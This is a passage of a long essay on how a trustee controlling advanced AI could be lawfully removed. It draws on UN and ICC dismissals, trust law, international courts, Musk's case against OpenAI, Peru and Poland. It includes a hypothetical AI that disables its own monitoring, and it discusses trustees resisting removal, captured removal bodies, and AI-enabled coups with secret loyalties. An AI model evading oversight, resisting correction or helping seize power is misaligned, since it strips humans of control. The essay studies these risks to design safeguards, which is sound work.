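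Meanwhile, Khan's two deputies are running the office. The ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* schedules the vote on a successor for December 2027, about 17 months after the dismissal. Khan had been on leave since May 2025, so by then the court will have gone more than two and a half years without an elected prosecutor at work.

### The six departures side by side

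| Official | Who wanted the removal | Formal ground | Deciding body | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, UN | Soviet Union | None, but it held that his term had ended | None | About two years from the Soviet veto | Resigned |
| Boutros-Ghali, UN | United States | None needed | Security Council, by one veto | About six months from the American announcement | Left at the end of his term |
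| Bustani, OPCW | United States | Lack of confidence | Conference of member states | 53 days from the request to resign | Dismissed, unlawfully according to the tribunal |
| Wolfowitz, World Bank | Staff and European governments | Breach of the Bank's rules | Executive directors, by negotiation | About six weeks from the first reports | Resigned |
| Kasai, World Health Organization | Members of his staff | Misconduct | Executive Board and regional governments | About 17 months from the complaint | Dismissed |
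| Khan, ICC | The Bureau and most member states | Serious misconduct and serious breach of duty | Assembly of States Parties | About two years from the first allegations | Dismissed, and disputes the decision |

Six cases are too few to establish general rules, but they show that leaders can be removed without a dismissal clause, as Bustani and Kasai were. An AI trustee should therefore not assume it is safe because its founding documents don't mention dismissal. Broad support is not reliable protection either, since Boutros-Ghali did not stay in office despite winning 14 of 15 votes.

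The two cases with a formal misconduct investigation, Kasai's and Khan's, took much longer than Bustani's dismissal or Wolfowitz's resignation, but a fair procedure may not have to be slow. Much of the delay in Khan's case arose because the court had no working procedure when the allegations arrived, and it could have written one years earlier. A slow decision also need not leave the accused official in charge. Kasai stopped work about seven months before he lost his post, and Khan 14 months before he lost his.

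### The officials who gave way

Histories of these organisations are much more likely to record officials who fought for their posts than those who kept their jobs by doing what a powerful government asked. If governments privately threatened twenty heads of organisations and sixteen complied, outsiders would see only four public disputes and might conclude that governments seldom interfere.

Lie's dealings with the United States give some idea of what compliance looks like. While he was resisting the Soviet Union, he let the FBI operate inside the UN's headquarters and dismissed American employees who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about Communist links. He may have thought this was right, or he may have wanted to keep American support. We know about it mainly because the employees sued.

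The missing cases could also make removal look less useful than it is. Some officials probably behave well because they fear dismissal, and others resign quietly once an investigation starts. The table includes neither group, so we cannot use its six cases to estimate how often a power of removal improves officials' conduct and how often it makes them obey the wrong people.

### What the heads did not control

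All six officials depended on states for almost everything they used. Governments paid the OPCW's budget and kept their chemical weapons until they destroyed them, so once the Conference had voted, Bustani had nothing he could keep, and his inspectors worked for someone else. Wolfowitz ran a bank that lent billions of dollars a year, but its loans needed the directors' approval. An AI trustee might have a copy of the model weights and computers it controls, so these cases show a lot about how states decide to dismiss someone but very little about how to make a trustee leave.

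Compensation would also achieve less if an AI trustee were wrongly dismissed than in Bustani's case. Bustani's successor took over an organisation with the same inspectors and rules, and part of the harm to Bustani himself was lost salary. Paying an AI trustee its lost salary would do nothing for humanity, the beneficiaries of the trust.

A threat to stop paying works only on someone who needs the money. An AI trustee that sold access to its models could have an income larger than the budgets of many governments. That would protect it from the kind of pressure the United States allegedly put on the OPCW, but it would also take away one of the few peaceful ways states have to force out a trustee who deserves to go.

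## Could any court decide that a trustee for humanity must go?

José Bustani's case reached judges only after he had lost his job. If a court decides whether to remove a trustee, someone has to prove the grounds for removal before the trustee leaves. Courts have removed ordinary trustees this way for centuries, and English judges still use a test from a family dispute over a brewery.

### The brewer's daughter

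Jacob Letterstedt, a Swedish brewer in Cape Town, died in 1862. His will named three executors to run the business and hold most of his estate for his daughter. Two of them died within four years, which left a local trust company, the Board of Executors, in sole charge. In 1874 the Board refunded £21,000 to settle a claim that it had overpaid itself. The daughter sued again in 1878, accusing the Board of fraud and asking for its removal, but the Cape court refused to remove it.

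She appealed to London and won. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the Privy Council rejected the accusation of fraud for lack of proof but removed the Board anyway. The judges said that in removing trustees "their main guide must be the welfare of the beneficiaries". The Board had charged extra commission it had no right to, and it was now running the estate alone, although Letterstedt had wanted three executors to run it together. The judges did not think hostility between trustee and beneficiary was enough by itself, but it counted here because the Board's overcharging had helped cause it.

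Because removal under this test is not a punishment, a judge can dismiss an honest trustee whose presence stops the trust from working, and can keep one who has made a mistake but is still the best person for the job. In an English dispute reported by Estates Gazette, the judge concluded that one trustee should go because he and a beneficiary could no longer work together, even though the beneficiary was largely to blame. A second trustee stayed, partly because he had a lot of experience with trusts.

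Beneficiaries cannot remove a trustee just by saying they have lost confidence in him. In a Bermuda case, WTLR's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2019), the judge accepted that one group of beneficiaries had lost confidence, but found no objective reason to think the trust was at risk. The same rule would protect an AI trustee that millions of people distrusted because of a false rumour.

American statutes are more specific. Section 706 of the Uniform Trust Code, the model for the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee*, lets a court remove a trustee on four grounds:

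1. The trustee has committed a serious breach of trust.
2. Cotrustees cannot cooperate, and this substantially impairs the running of the trust.
3. The trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and removal best serves the beneficiaries.
4. Circumstances have changed substantially, or all the qualified beneficiaries ask for removal. The court must also find that removal best serves the beneficiaries, that it is consistent with the trust's material purposes, and that a suitable successor is available.

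According to the drafters' official commentary, several small breaches can add up to a serious one. *Multiple Breaches of Trust Can Constitute "Significant Breach" to Remove Trustee*, from Nonprofit Issues, reports that a court relied on this when it upheld the removal of a charity trustee named Lipschultz. The commentary also defines the beneficiaries' interests by the terms of the trust, not by what the beneficiaries say they want. A judge would therefore look at what the AI trustee had promised humanity, which is much easier to find out than what 8 billion people would prefer.

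The terms of a trust can also make removal harder. Greenleaf Trust points out that Michigan's version of section 706 is only a default, so a settlor can write different rules. An AI trustee that drafts its own terms could narrow the grounds for removal before any judge hears a case.

### A trustee nobody else can replace

Suppose a foundation called Harbour controls the world's most capable AI system. Its engineers discover that the system has been disabling its own monitoring for nine days. They fix the fault, but Harbour's five directors hide it from the public and inspectors. An engineer reveals it a year later. By then, Harbour's 600 staff are the only people who know how to run the system safely.

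The directors have probably committed a serious breach. The commentary on section 706 singles out a failure to inform beneficiaries as an appropriate reason for removal, because such a failure may hide something worse. But the judge still has discretion, and under *Letterstedt* must consider what would follow removal. If Harbour loses control of the system to people who do not understand it, humanity could be worse off.

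A judge could compare the risks over time. Suppose leaving the directors in place carries a 3% chance of a disaster each year, because they may hide the next failure too. Replacing everyone at Harbour carries a 10% chance in the first year, while the new people learn, and 1% a year after that. Replacing only the directors carries a 4% chance in the first year and 1% a year after that.

| Chance of a disaster within | Keep everyone | Replace everyone | Replace only the directors |
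|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 years | 26% | 18% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a judge who looks only at the next few months will nearly always keep the trustee. They also show that "the only group able to run the system" is usually larger than the group that decided to hide the failure. The judge can dismiss five directors and keep 600 staff at work. That would not work if the staff quit in protest, so the judge would want to know how many would stay.

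If being irreplaceable protected a trustee from removal, every AI trustee would have a reason to become irreplaceable, for example by keeping poor documentation and refusing to train outsiders. The trust's terms should therefore require the trustee to keep a successor ready, and treat failure to do so as a breach.

A judge can weigh any of this only if the case reaches a court that can deal with it. That depends on four things:

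1. who may sue
2. what law the court applies
3. whether the judges can assess the evidence
4. whether anyone will obey the order.

### The International Court of Justice

Nobody could sue Harbour at the International Court of Justice, the obvious candidate for a court that serves the whole world, because only states may be parties to its cases. Kenya could sue the country where Harbour operates, for failing to supervise it, but a Kenyan citizen could not.

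The state that Kenya sued would also have to consent. A state can consent in advance to a wide range of cases, agree to a particular case, or join a treaty that sends disputes to the court. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels, and China has not given any. Both joined the Genocide Convention but opted out of the clause that would let other members take them to the court.

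The UN General Assembly can avoid the problem of consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question, as it did on climate change. In July 2025, the court advised that states have a duty to protect the climate, that they owe this duty to all other states, and that it includes regulating private companies. A similar opinion on AI could say what a host state must do about a reckless developer. But advisory opinions are not binding, and South Africa stayed in Namibia after the court advised that it had to leave.

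Kenya would also need standing. In 1966 the court turned away Ethiopia and Liberia because South Africa did not owe them the duties they were trying to enforce. Since then, it has accepted that a state can owe some duties to every other state, or to every member of a treaty, and that any of them can sue. It applied this in *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), which concerned Hissène Habré, a former dictator of Chad who had lived in Senegal since 1990. Belgium wanted Senegal either to prosecute him for torture or to extradite him. The court's reasoning on standing went roughly as follows:

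1. All members of the Convention against Torture share an interest in preventing torture and in punishing torturers.
2. Each member therefore owes its duties under the convention to all the others.
3. If a state had to show that a breach had specially affected it, in many cases no state could sue.
4. Any member can therefore ask the court to end a breach by another member.

The court ordered Senegal to begin a prosecution without further delay unless it extradited him. A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

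The Gambia, a small country in West Africa, relied on the same principle in 2019 when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya in January 2020, about ten weeks after The Gambia sued, which is fast for any court. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had not suffered any injury, but the court rejected that objection by 15 votes to 1 in 2022.

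These cases are a fairly good answer to the 1966 ruling, but both depended on a treaty that set out the duties and gave the court jurisdiction. No such treaty exists for AI. If one did, and each member promised all the others to supervise any AI trustee on its territory, a small country with no AI industry could sue on everyone's behalf. It would be suing the host country, not the trustee, so the court could order the host to remove the trustee but could not remove it directly.

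Evidence would be another weak point. The court can appoint experts but seldom does. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, it asked Britain for naval orders about warships that had struck mines off Albania. Britain refused for reasons of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against Britain. An AI trustee and its host could rely on secrecy in the same way.

If the host ignored the judgment, the winning state could go to the Security Council. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, after the court ruled against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The United States and China, the most likely hosts of an AI trustee, could both veto such a resolution.

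### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The law of the sea convention created a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, that is in some respects better suited to a trustee for humanity. Its eleven judges come from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. It hears disputes about mining the deep seabed, which the Seabed Authority manages on behalf of mankind. Both the Authority and mining companies with contracts can be parties to a case. The convention requires each member state to enforce the Chamber's decisions as if its own highest court had made them.

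The Chamber's main weakness is article 189 of the convention, which forbids it to replace the Authority's discretion with its own. The Chamber also cannot strike down the Authority's rules. It can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers, or broke a contract or the convention in a particular case, and it can award damages.

Suppose an AI treaty copied article 189, and Harbour released a model that many scientists considered unsafe. If the treaty left releases to Harbour's judgement, the court could not decide that the release was unwise. It could act if Harbour had skipped a compulsory test, or released the model early to help a director's other company. States had good reason to include article 189, because without it a losing party could ask eleven lawyers to make the Authority's decisions. But a trustee with wide discretion can do great harm without exceeding its powers.

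The convention provides for one kind of removal by judges. If a member of the Authority's staff has a financial interest in seabed mining or reveals industrial secrets, an affected state or company can have the matter sent to a tribunal. If the tribunal recommends dismissal, the secretary-general must dismiss that person. The narrow grounds and mandatory dismissal would be a useful model for AI. But the procedure doesn't work for a secretary-general who breaks the same rules, because he would have to dismiss himself.

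### Musk's case against OpenAI

National courts have much stronger powers than international ones, and in 2026 one heard a request to remove the leaders of an AI developer. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit business. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he asked the court to remove both men, undo the company's restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. He claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and accused Microsoft, a major investor, of aiding the breach.

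Musk claimed standing because he had donated $38 million for a charitable purpose. OpenAI disputed this, partly because the money had passed through intermediaries, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. Musk's right to sue came from his donations, so someone who had given nothing could not have made the same argument, even though OpenAI had promised to benefit them too.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, so nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. California allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws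 out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about the plans for a for-profit business since 2017.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact rather than law. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that his company xAI has a separate appeal in the same court over trade secrets.

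A deadline makes less sense for removing a trustee than for recovering money. Money claims have deadlines because memories fade and people need to know when old disputes are over, but the question in a removal case is whether the trustee should stay. In *Letterstedt*, the judges removed the Board because of how it would probably behave in future, even though the 1874 settlement prevented the daughter from reopening its earlier accounts. A court for AI trustees could likewise rule out old claims for compensation while still considering old conduct as evidence.

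The case also showed that a national court can obtain private records. The jury saw emails, text messages and Brockman's diaries, most of which outsiders would never otherwise have read. If the judge had ordered Altman to leave, she could have punished him for disobeying, because he and the company are in California.

But Musk also owns a rival AI company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a campaign against it that included a "fake takeover bid". A competitor's complaint can still be true, and competitors are often the only people with enough money and knowledge to bring one. That is a reason to let them present evidence, but not to let them help choose the next trustee.

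### A lawsuit to freeze AI development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund brought a much broader case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Nagle, in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, the non-profits want a judge to stop the AI developers from building or releasing anything more capable than their best current models, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

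The plaintiffs' case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, as does the state's own suit against OpenAI, and not on any duty to humanity. That law applies to Google as much as to a company that a charity controls. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A similar rule would be useful against an AI trustee that blamed its system for a disaster.

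A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to have standing under this law. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. The argument has a fair chance in California, because the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. It would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a group cannot obtain standing merely by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

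Ordinary businesses and charities need some protection from strangers' lawsuits, but it is slightly absurd that people who fear human extinction must show a judge their staff costs to sue. A trust for humanity could avoid the problem by listing who may complain, such as any state, a certain number of citizens from several countries, or the trustee's own employees.

The plaintiffs asked for a freeze, so a win would not remove anyone from their job. Florida has similarly asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

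A judge might find these orders harder to supervise than a removal, because experts can disagree about whether one model is more capable than another, while it is usually obvious whether a dismissed director still has his job. California judges also have no inspectors to check compliance with a freeze. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models* reports that the founder of one of the non-profits has said a freeze would need government inspections and a clear definition of the banned work.

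### Designing a tribunal for AI trustees

A treaty could create a new tribunal that had jurisdiction over the AI trustee and let parties other than states bring complaints. The treaty would also have to say how judges are appointed. If appointments require consensus, one state can block them. This happened at the World Trade Organization, where the United States blocked every appointment of appeal judges from 2017. By December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case.

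The International Court of Justice has a better system for electing judges, who need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, where the veto does not apply. In 2017, Britain's candidate withdrew because he could not win a majority in the Assembly, which left the court without a British judge for the first time. An AI tribunal could hold similar elections and let judges stay until someone replaces them, so that nobody could shut it down by refusing to vote.

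Few judges could tell whether Harbour's fault was dangerous or trivial. The law of the sea convention allows a court to choose at least two scientific experts to sit with the judges without voting. English judges in ship collision cases have for centuries taken advice on seamanship from experienced mariners, called assessors. Both sides should be able to see and challenge what such advisers tell the judges, because private advice could decide the case.

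The tribunal would also need a way to handle secret evidence. In cases about suspected terrorists, British courts appoint a "special advocate", a lawyer with security clearance who sees the evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the suspect afterwards. In a case about an AI trustee, the trustee would usually hold the secrets, so the special advocate would act for the people complaining. The tribunal should also be able to assume the worst if a trustee refuses to show it a document, unlike the court in *Corfu Channel*.

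The daughter in *Letterstedt* waited nearly six years for her order. Like a Utah court, a tribunal would need the power to suspend a trustee while it heard the case. Let p be the probability that the trustee should go, L the harm from leaving a bad trustee in charge during the case, and S the harm from suspending a good one. Suspension is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × S,

or when p is greater than S ÷ (S + L). If leaving a bad trustee in charge is ten times as harmful as suspending a good one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A tribunal could therefore suspend a trustee that it thought was probably innocent.

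But such a low threshold encourages false accusations. A rival could keep the trustee permanently suspended by making a plausible complaint every few months. The treaty could limit each suspension to, say, sixty days, require new evidence for another, and let the staff run the existing system but not train a new one. Where a suspension would be dangerous, as it might be at Harbour, S is much larger, so the threshold is higher.

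### Is removal too political for judges?

Many people would object that judges should not make this decision at all, because a tribunal that dismissed an AI trustee for being "bad for humanity" would itself be governing humanity. Deciding whether to trust someone with the most powerful technology in the world means weighing risk, fairness and progress. Nobody elected the judges to do that, and legal training does not help much with it.

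This is a good objection to a broad test such as the one in *Letterstedt*, because the welfare of humanity, unlike that of one brewer's daughter, could include almost anything. The best reply is to give the tribunal a short list of grounds for removal that states agree on before any trustee takes office.

| Questions for the tribunal | Questions for a political body |
|---|---|
| Did the trustee hide a safety failure that it had to report? | Is the trustee developing AI too quickly? |
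| Did it refuse an inspection? | Was it wise to release the latest model? |
| Did a director take money from a company that wanted access? | Has it shared the benefits fairly between countries? |
| Did it fail to keep a successor ready? | Would someone else do the job better? |

Courts already decide questions like those on the left, even when the result is highly political. In South Korea, parliament can impeach the president, which suspends the president from office, but the Constitutional Court decides whether the removal is permanent. In 2004, the court found that President Roh Moo-hyun had broken election law, but not seriously enough to justify removal, and he returned to office after two months. In April 2025, 111 days after parliament suspended President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, the court unanimously removed him. Both decisions angered millions of people, but the losing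 side obeyed them. The Bustani ruling also supports giving judges a role, because it required an independent body to hear the accused before a dismissal for misconduct.

The Korean court makes a political judgement when it decides whether a breach is serious enough, and an AI tribunal could not entirely avoid doing the same. But the tribunal would be judging conduct that the trustee knew was forbidden, and it would have to publish its reasons. Its legitimacy would come from the states that had agreed to the rules in advance, so it would not need to claim to speak for humanity.

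A short list of grounds for removal still leaves some bad trustees in place. Suppose Harbour reports every failure, welcomes inspectors and keeps a successor ready, but is slowly making a few countries extremely rich while the rest fall behind. It has broken none of the rules in the left-hand column, so the tribunal would have to let it stay.

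## Could the removal power be used to seize control of AI?

Harbour's directors are making a few countries rich without breaking any rule. A wider power of removal would let a council dismiss them whenever it lost confidence in them, without having to prove anything to a tribunal. But the council could also dismiss them for refusing to give its members early access to the next model, and then appoint people who would agree.

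The general argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A body that can dismiss an AI trustee at will and choose the successor can direct the trustee by threatening dismissal.
2. Control of advanced AI is worth a great deal.
3. People who want that control will go after whoever can give it to them most easily.
4. The removing body will therefore become a target, and whoever captures it may be able to seize the AI.

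If this is right, a power meant to protect humanity from a bad trustee could let someone worse take control of the technology. But each premise holds only under certain conditions.

### Dismissing the trustee and choosing the next one

The first premise combines two powers, and a removing body could have either one without the other.

| | The body also chooses the successor | Someone else chooses the successor |
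|---|---|---|
| Dismissal at will | It can direct the trustee by threat, or install its own candidate. | It can threaten the trustee, but the next one may be no more obedient. |
| Dismissal on stated grounds | It must prove a breach, but gains control of the AI if it succeeds. | It can threaten only a trustee with something to hide, and gains little by carrying out the threat. |

The safest combination is to require grounds for removal and let a different body choose the successor, but a council could still use its power to blackmail a trustee. If it discovers that a trustee hid an accident, it can offer to keep quiet in return for favours. Letting several bodies bring a case would help, because the council could not then promise that the accident would stay secret.

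Separating the power to remove trustees from the power to replace them achieves much less if the body that removes them can do so at will. Suppose a council can dismiss trustees, a lottery picks each replacement from a list of five people, and the council secretly controls one of them. One dismissal gives the council a 20% chance of getting its own candidate. If it can keep dismissing people it dislikes, and they do not return to the list, three dismissals raise the chance to 60%.

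Some constitutions join the power to remove a leader with the power to choose a replacement. Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one, which it has done once, in 1982. This avoids a gap in government and prevents parties that agree on nothing else from bringing down a chancellor. But German voters can later vote out the members of parliament who made the choice, while humanity could not vote out a council of states.

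### Peru's "moral incapacity" clause

Grounds for removal protect a trustee only if they have a definite meaning. Peru's constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity". Fernando Tuesta, a former head of Peru's elections office, says in the Georgetown Americas Institute's *The State of Democracy in Peru* (2026) that the clause dates from the nineteenth century and originally covered medical problems. Congress gave it an ethical meaning in 2000 to remove Alberto Fujimori, who had fled to Japan during a bribery scandal.

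Removing a president takes two-thirds of Congress, which meant 87 of the 130 members until Peru added a second chamber in 2026. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR, 2020) warned that the lack of an objective definition gives Congress wide discretion. In practice, two-thirds of its members could dismiss a president almost at will.

In December 2017, Peru's Congress voted on whether to remove President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski over his business dealings with Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that had bribed officials across Latin America. According to the Baker Institute, the motion failed only because ten members of former president Alberto Fujimori's political movement abstained. Three days later, Kuczynski pardoned Fujimori, who was serving 25 years in prison. A legislator from the movement said the government had promised the pardon in return for support (MercoPress,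 *Divided Fujimori opposition helped Kuczynski avoid removal from office*, 2017). The government had denied that a pardon would be part of any political deal.

If there was a deal, it clearly shows how a threat can be used to direct an office-holder. The deal would have needed only ten of the 130 legislators, because their votes decided the result. Someone who wanted to control an AI trustee might likewise need to capture only a few members of the removing body. Kuczynski gained only three months from the pardon, because he resigned in March 2018 before a second vote.

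Congress removed his successor, Martín Vizcarra, in November 2020, while prosecutors were still investigating him. The head of Congress, Manuel Merino, became president. In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Congress on the day it was due to vote on his removal. Congress removed him anyway, and police arrested him. An AI trustee who feared dismissal might also try to shut down the body about to remove them, with much better means than Castillo had.

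Congress then removed Dina Boluarte in October 2025, and its head, José Jerí, took over. Four months later it removed Jerí too, by censuring him as head of Congress, the post through which he held the presidency. CNN's *Peru’s leader José Jerí ousted over ‘Chifa-gate’ scandal* (2026) gives the vote as 75 to 24. That would have fallen short of the 87 votes needed under the moral incapacity clause. But a censure needed only 58, according to Swissinfo's *Congresso do Peru destitui presidente interino José Jerí*, so a high threshold gives little protection if there is a second route with a lower one.

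The threat of removal also affects presidents who stay in office. Tuesta uses "hypopresidentialism" for an executive so weak it can hardly govern. GIS Reports' *Peru’s presidency up for grabs but congress still in charge* called Jerí's government an "administrative extension of the legislature's dominance". Congress has also passed laws that threaten the independence of Peru's judges, according to AP's *What to know about the removal of Peru’s president* (2026). Sosa-Villagarcia, Incio and Arce argue in *The Rise of Legislative Authoritarianism* that even a fragmented legislature can concentrate power this way.

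Peru's troubles have other causes besides the clause. Its parties are very weak, and there was serious evidence against some of the presidents. In 2025, a court convicted Vizcarra of taking bribes. Between 2001 and 2016, three presidents in a row completed their terms without a majority in Congress, even though the clause was already in force. This makes the clause look less harmful, but it also means that a vague power can go unused for fifteen years and still be dangerous once a hostile majority wants to use it.

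### Poland's retirement age

Precise grounds for removal are not enough either if a government can remove people by other means. Poland's government said that its judges could be dismissed only for the most serious disciplinary offences or after a final criminal conviction. It then forced judges out by lowering their retirement age.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Poland* (2019) describes a change in April 2018 that lowered the retirement age for judges of Poland's Supreme Court from 70 to 65, even for those already in office. The change immediately affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, whose six-year term under the constitution ran until 2020. Judges could ask the president of Poland to let them stay for another three years, and then for three more. He did not have to give reasons, and nobody could challenge his decision in court.

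The government had a plausible defence. It said it wanted to match the general retirement age and improve the balance of ages on the court. It also pointed out that 17 of the 27 judges had joined the court when the limit was 65.

The EU's judges accepted that such aims can be legitimate, but doubted that they were the real ones. The government's memorandum on the bill suggested that the aim might be to sideline a particular group of judges. Cutting the retirement age by five years made little sense when the law also allowed extensions of up to six. Other Polish workers could retire at the general retirement age but did not have to. The law also had no transitional period for judges already in office.

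The extensions also gave a judge waiting for the president's answer a reason to please him, which is the usual drawback of a renewable term.

A council could do something similar to an AI trustee. It might require every director to retire after eight years, or to obtain a new security clearance, and reserve the right to make exceptions. It would not have to accuse anyone of misconduct under either rule. A tribunal should therefore be able to review any rule that ends the terms of people already in office, as well as formal dismissals.

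Poland's judges got their jobs back fairly quickly. The European Commission sued on 2 October 2018, and 17 days later the EU court provisionally ordered Poland to suspend the measures that had removed them. Poland repealed the measures from 1 January 2019 and reinstated the judges, about six months before the final ruling. But this worked because Poland had accepted the court's authority before the dispute. An AI trustee's directors would have no such protection unless a treaty gave a court that authority in advance.

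### Is the removing body the easiest target?

The second premise, that control of advanced AI is worth a great deal, is hard to deny if one trustee is far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker if five developers have similar models, because someone who seizes one developer gains little that the other four cannot match. Seizing the trustee's office is also worth less if courts and inspectors make every successor keep the trust's promises.

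The third premise depends on what else an attacker could do. Someone who wants to control the AI could bribe the trustee's directors, steal the model weights or persuade the host government to take over the data centres. The removing body is the best target only if capturing it is easier than any of these.

The removal power may well be used to seize control of AI, because the panel of protectors that holds it may be easier to capture than the developer. A leading developer can afford to guard its weights, while the panel may have five part-time members and a small office. Capturing the panel also makes the seizure look lawful, so police and customers have less reason to resist. The panel therefore needs security comparable to the trustee's, which would cost far more than such bodies usually spend.

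### Comparing the risks

Even if the removing body is a target, humanity may be better off with it than without it. A simple comparison uses five estimates. Let b be the probability that the trustee is bad, a the probability that the body acts if so, and H the harm it would avoid by acting. Let c be the probability that someone captures the body and uses it to seize the AI, and S the harm this would cause. The power does more good than harm if

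b × a × H > c × S.

Suppose that over ten years b is 10%, a is 50% and c is 2%. Let H be 100 units of harm and S be 150, assuming a deliberate seizure does more harm than an ordinary bad trustee. All of these numbers are invented. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, and the expected cost is 0.02 × 150 = 3, so the power is worth having.

The next table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

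| Estimate | Range | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee is bad (b) | 5% to 20% | −0.5 to +7 |
| Body acts (a) | 25% to 75% | −0.5 to +4.5 |
| Harm avoided (H) | 50 to 200 | −0.5 to +7 |
| Body is used for a seizure (c) | 0.2% to 20% | +4.7 to −25 |
| Harm of a seizure (S) | 75 to 300 | +3.5 to −1 |

The answer depends mainly on the probability of a seizure (c), because that is the number we know least about. Bad trustees and slow regulators are well documented, but nobody has yet held a power to dismiss the trustee of a technology like this. One reasonable person might estimate the probability at 0.2% and another at 20%. If the other estimates stay the same, the power stops being worthwhile when c exceeds 5 ÷ 150, or about 3.3%.

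The design of the power affects this probability. Suppose a body that can dismiss trustees at will and choose their successors acts against 70% of bad trustees, but has a 10% chance of being used to seize control. Its expected benefit is 7 and its expected harm is 15. A body that needs grounds for dismissal and has no say in the succession might act against only 40% of bad trustees, but with a 1% chance of being used for a seizure. Its expected benefit is then 4 and its expected harm is 1.5. In this example, the weaker power is better for humanity, although it leaves more bad trustees in office.

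The comparison leaves out a drawback of the removal power, wrongful removals by an honest body, and a benefit, deterrence.

### When the staff are AI systems

Capturing an institution has usually required the cooperation of many people. Merino became president of Peru through a vote of 105 to 19, but he resigned five days later, after two protesters died and most of his ministers quit. OpenAI's employees had a similar influence after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

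Advanced AI could remove this obstacle. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems will no longer need people who might refuse. They identify three main dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI internally, also warns that a small group could carry out such a coup, and that outsiders who gained access to the system might attempt one.

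Someone who captured a removing body could gain that access without breaking in. Suppose Harbour's AI does most of the work of its 600 staff and obeys anyone with the directors' credentials. A captured council dismisses the directors, appoints its own people and gives them the credentials. The AI carries out their orders the same afternoon, whether or not the dismissal was lawful.

This could change the result of the comparison. Suppose the 2% estimate is based on human staff defeating three out of four attempted seizures. If AI systems replaced most of the staff and only one in four attempts failed, the probability of a seizure would triple to 6%. The expected harm would then rise from 3 to 9, which is more than the benefit of 5.

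One reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI carrying it out. They could not easily use humans to control it, so an AI with its own goals might take power for itself. That might discourage a careful attacker, but it would make the attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and having outsiders check them for secret loyalties. Such an AI could refuse orders from an unlawful successor. But it would have to judge which dismissals are lawful, and a bad trustee who controlled its training could teach it to regard every dismissal as a coup. It would be safer for the AI to accept a new trustee only after a court outside the removing body had confirmed the change.

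### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to choose the successor in advance, so that the removing body cannot appoint its own candidate. But the successor then has a reason to get the trustee removed, and an attacker can gain control of the successor before arranging the dismissal. A lottery among several qualified successors makes this harder, provided the body cannot keep dismissing people until it gets the one it wants. Successors chosen years earlier may also know little about current AI systems.

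A second safeguard would bar members of the removing body from taking the trustee's office. Merino and Jerí each led the Congress that removed the president they replaced, so they stood to gain from the vote. A ban would take away that incentive, but it would also exclude some of the people who know most about the trustee. Members could still help a friend or business partner, so the ban would have to cover close associates. It would also have to continue for several years after a member left.

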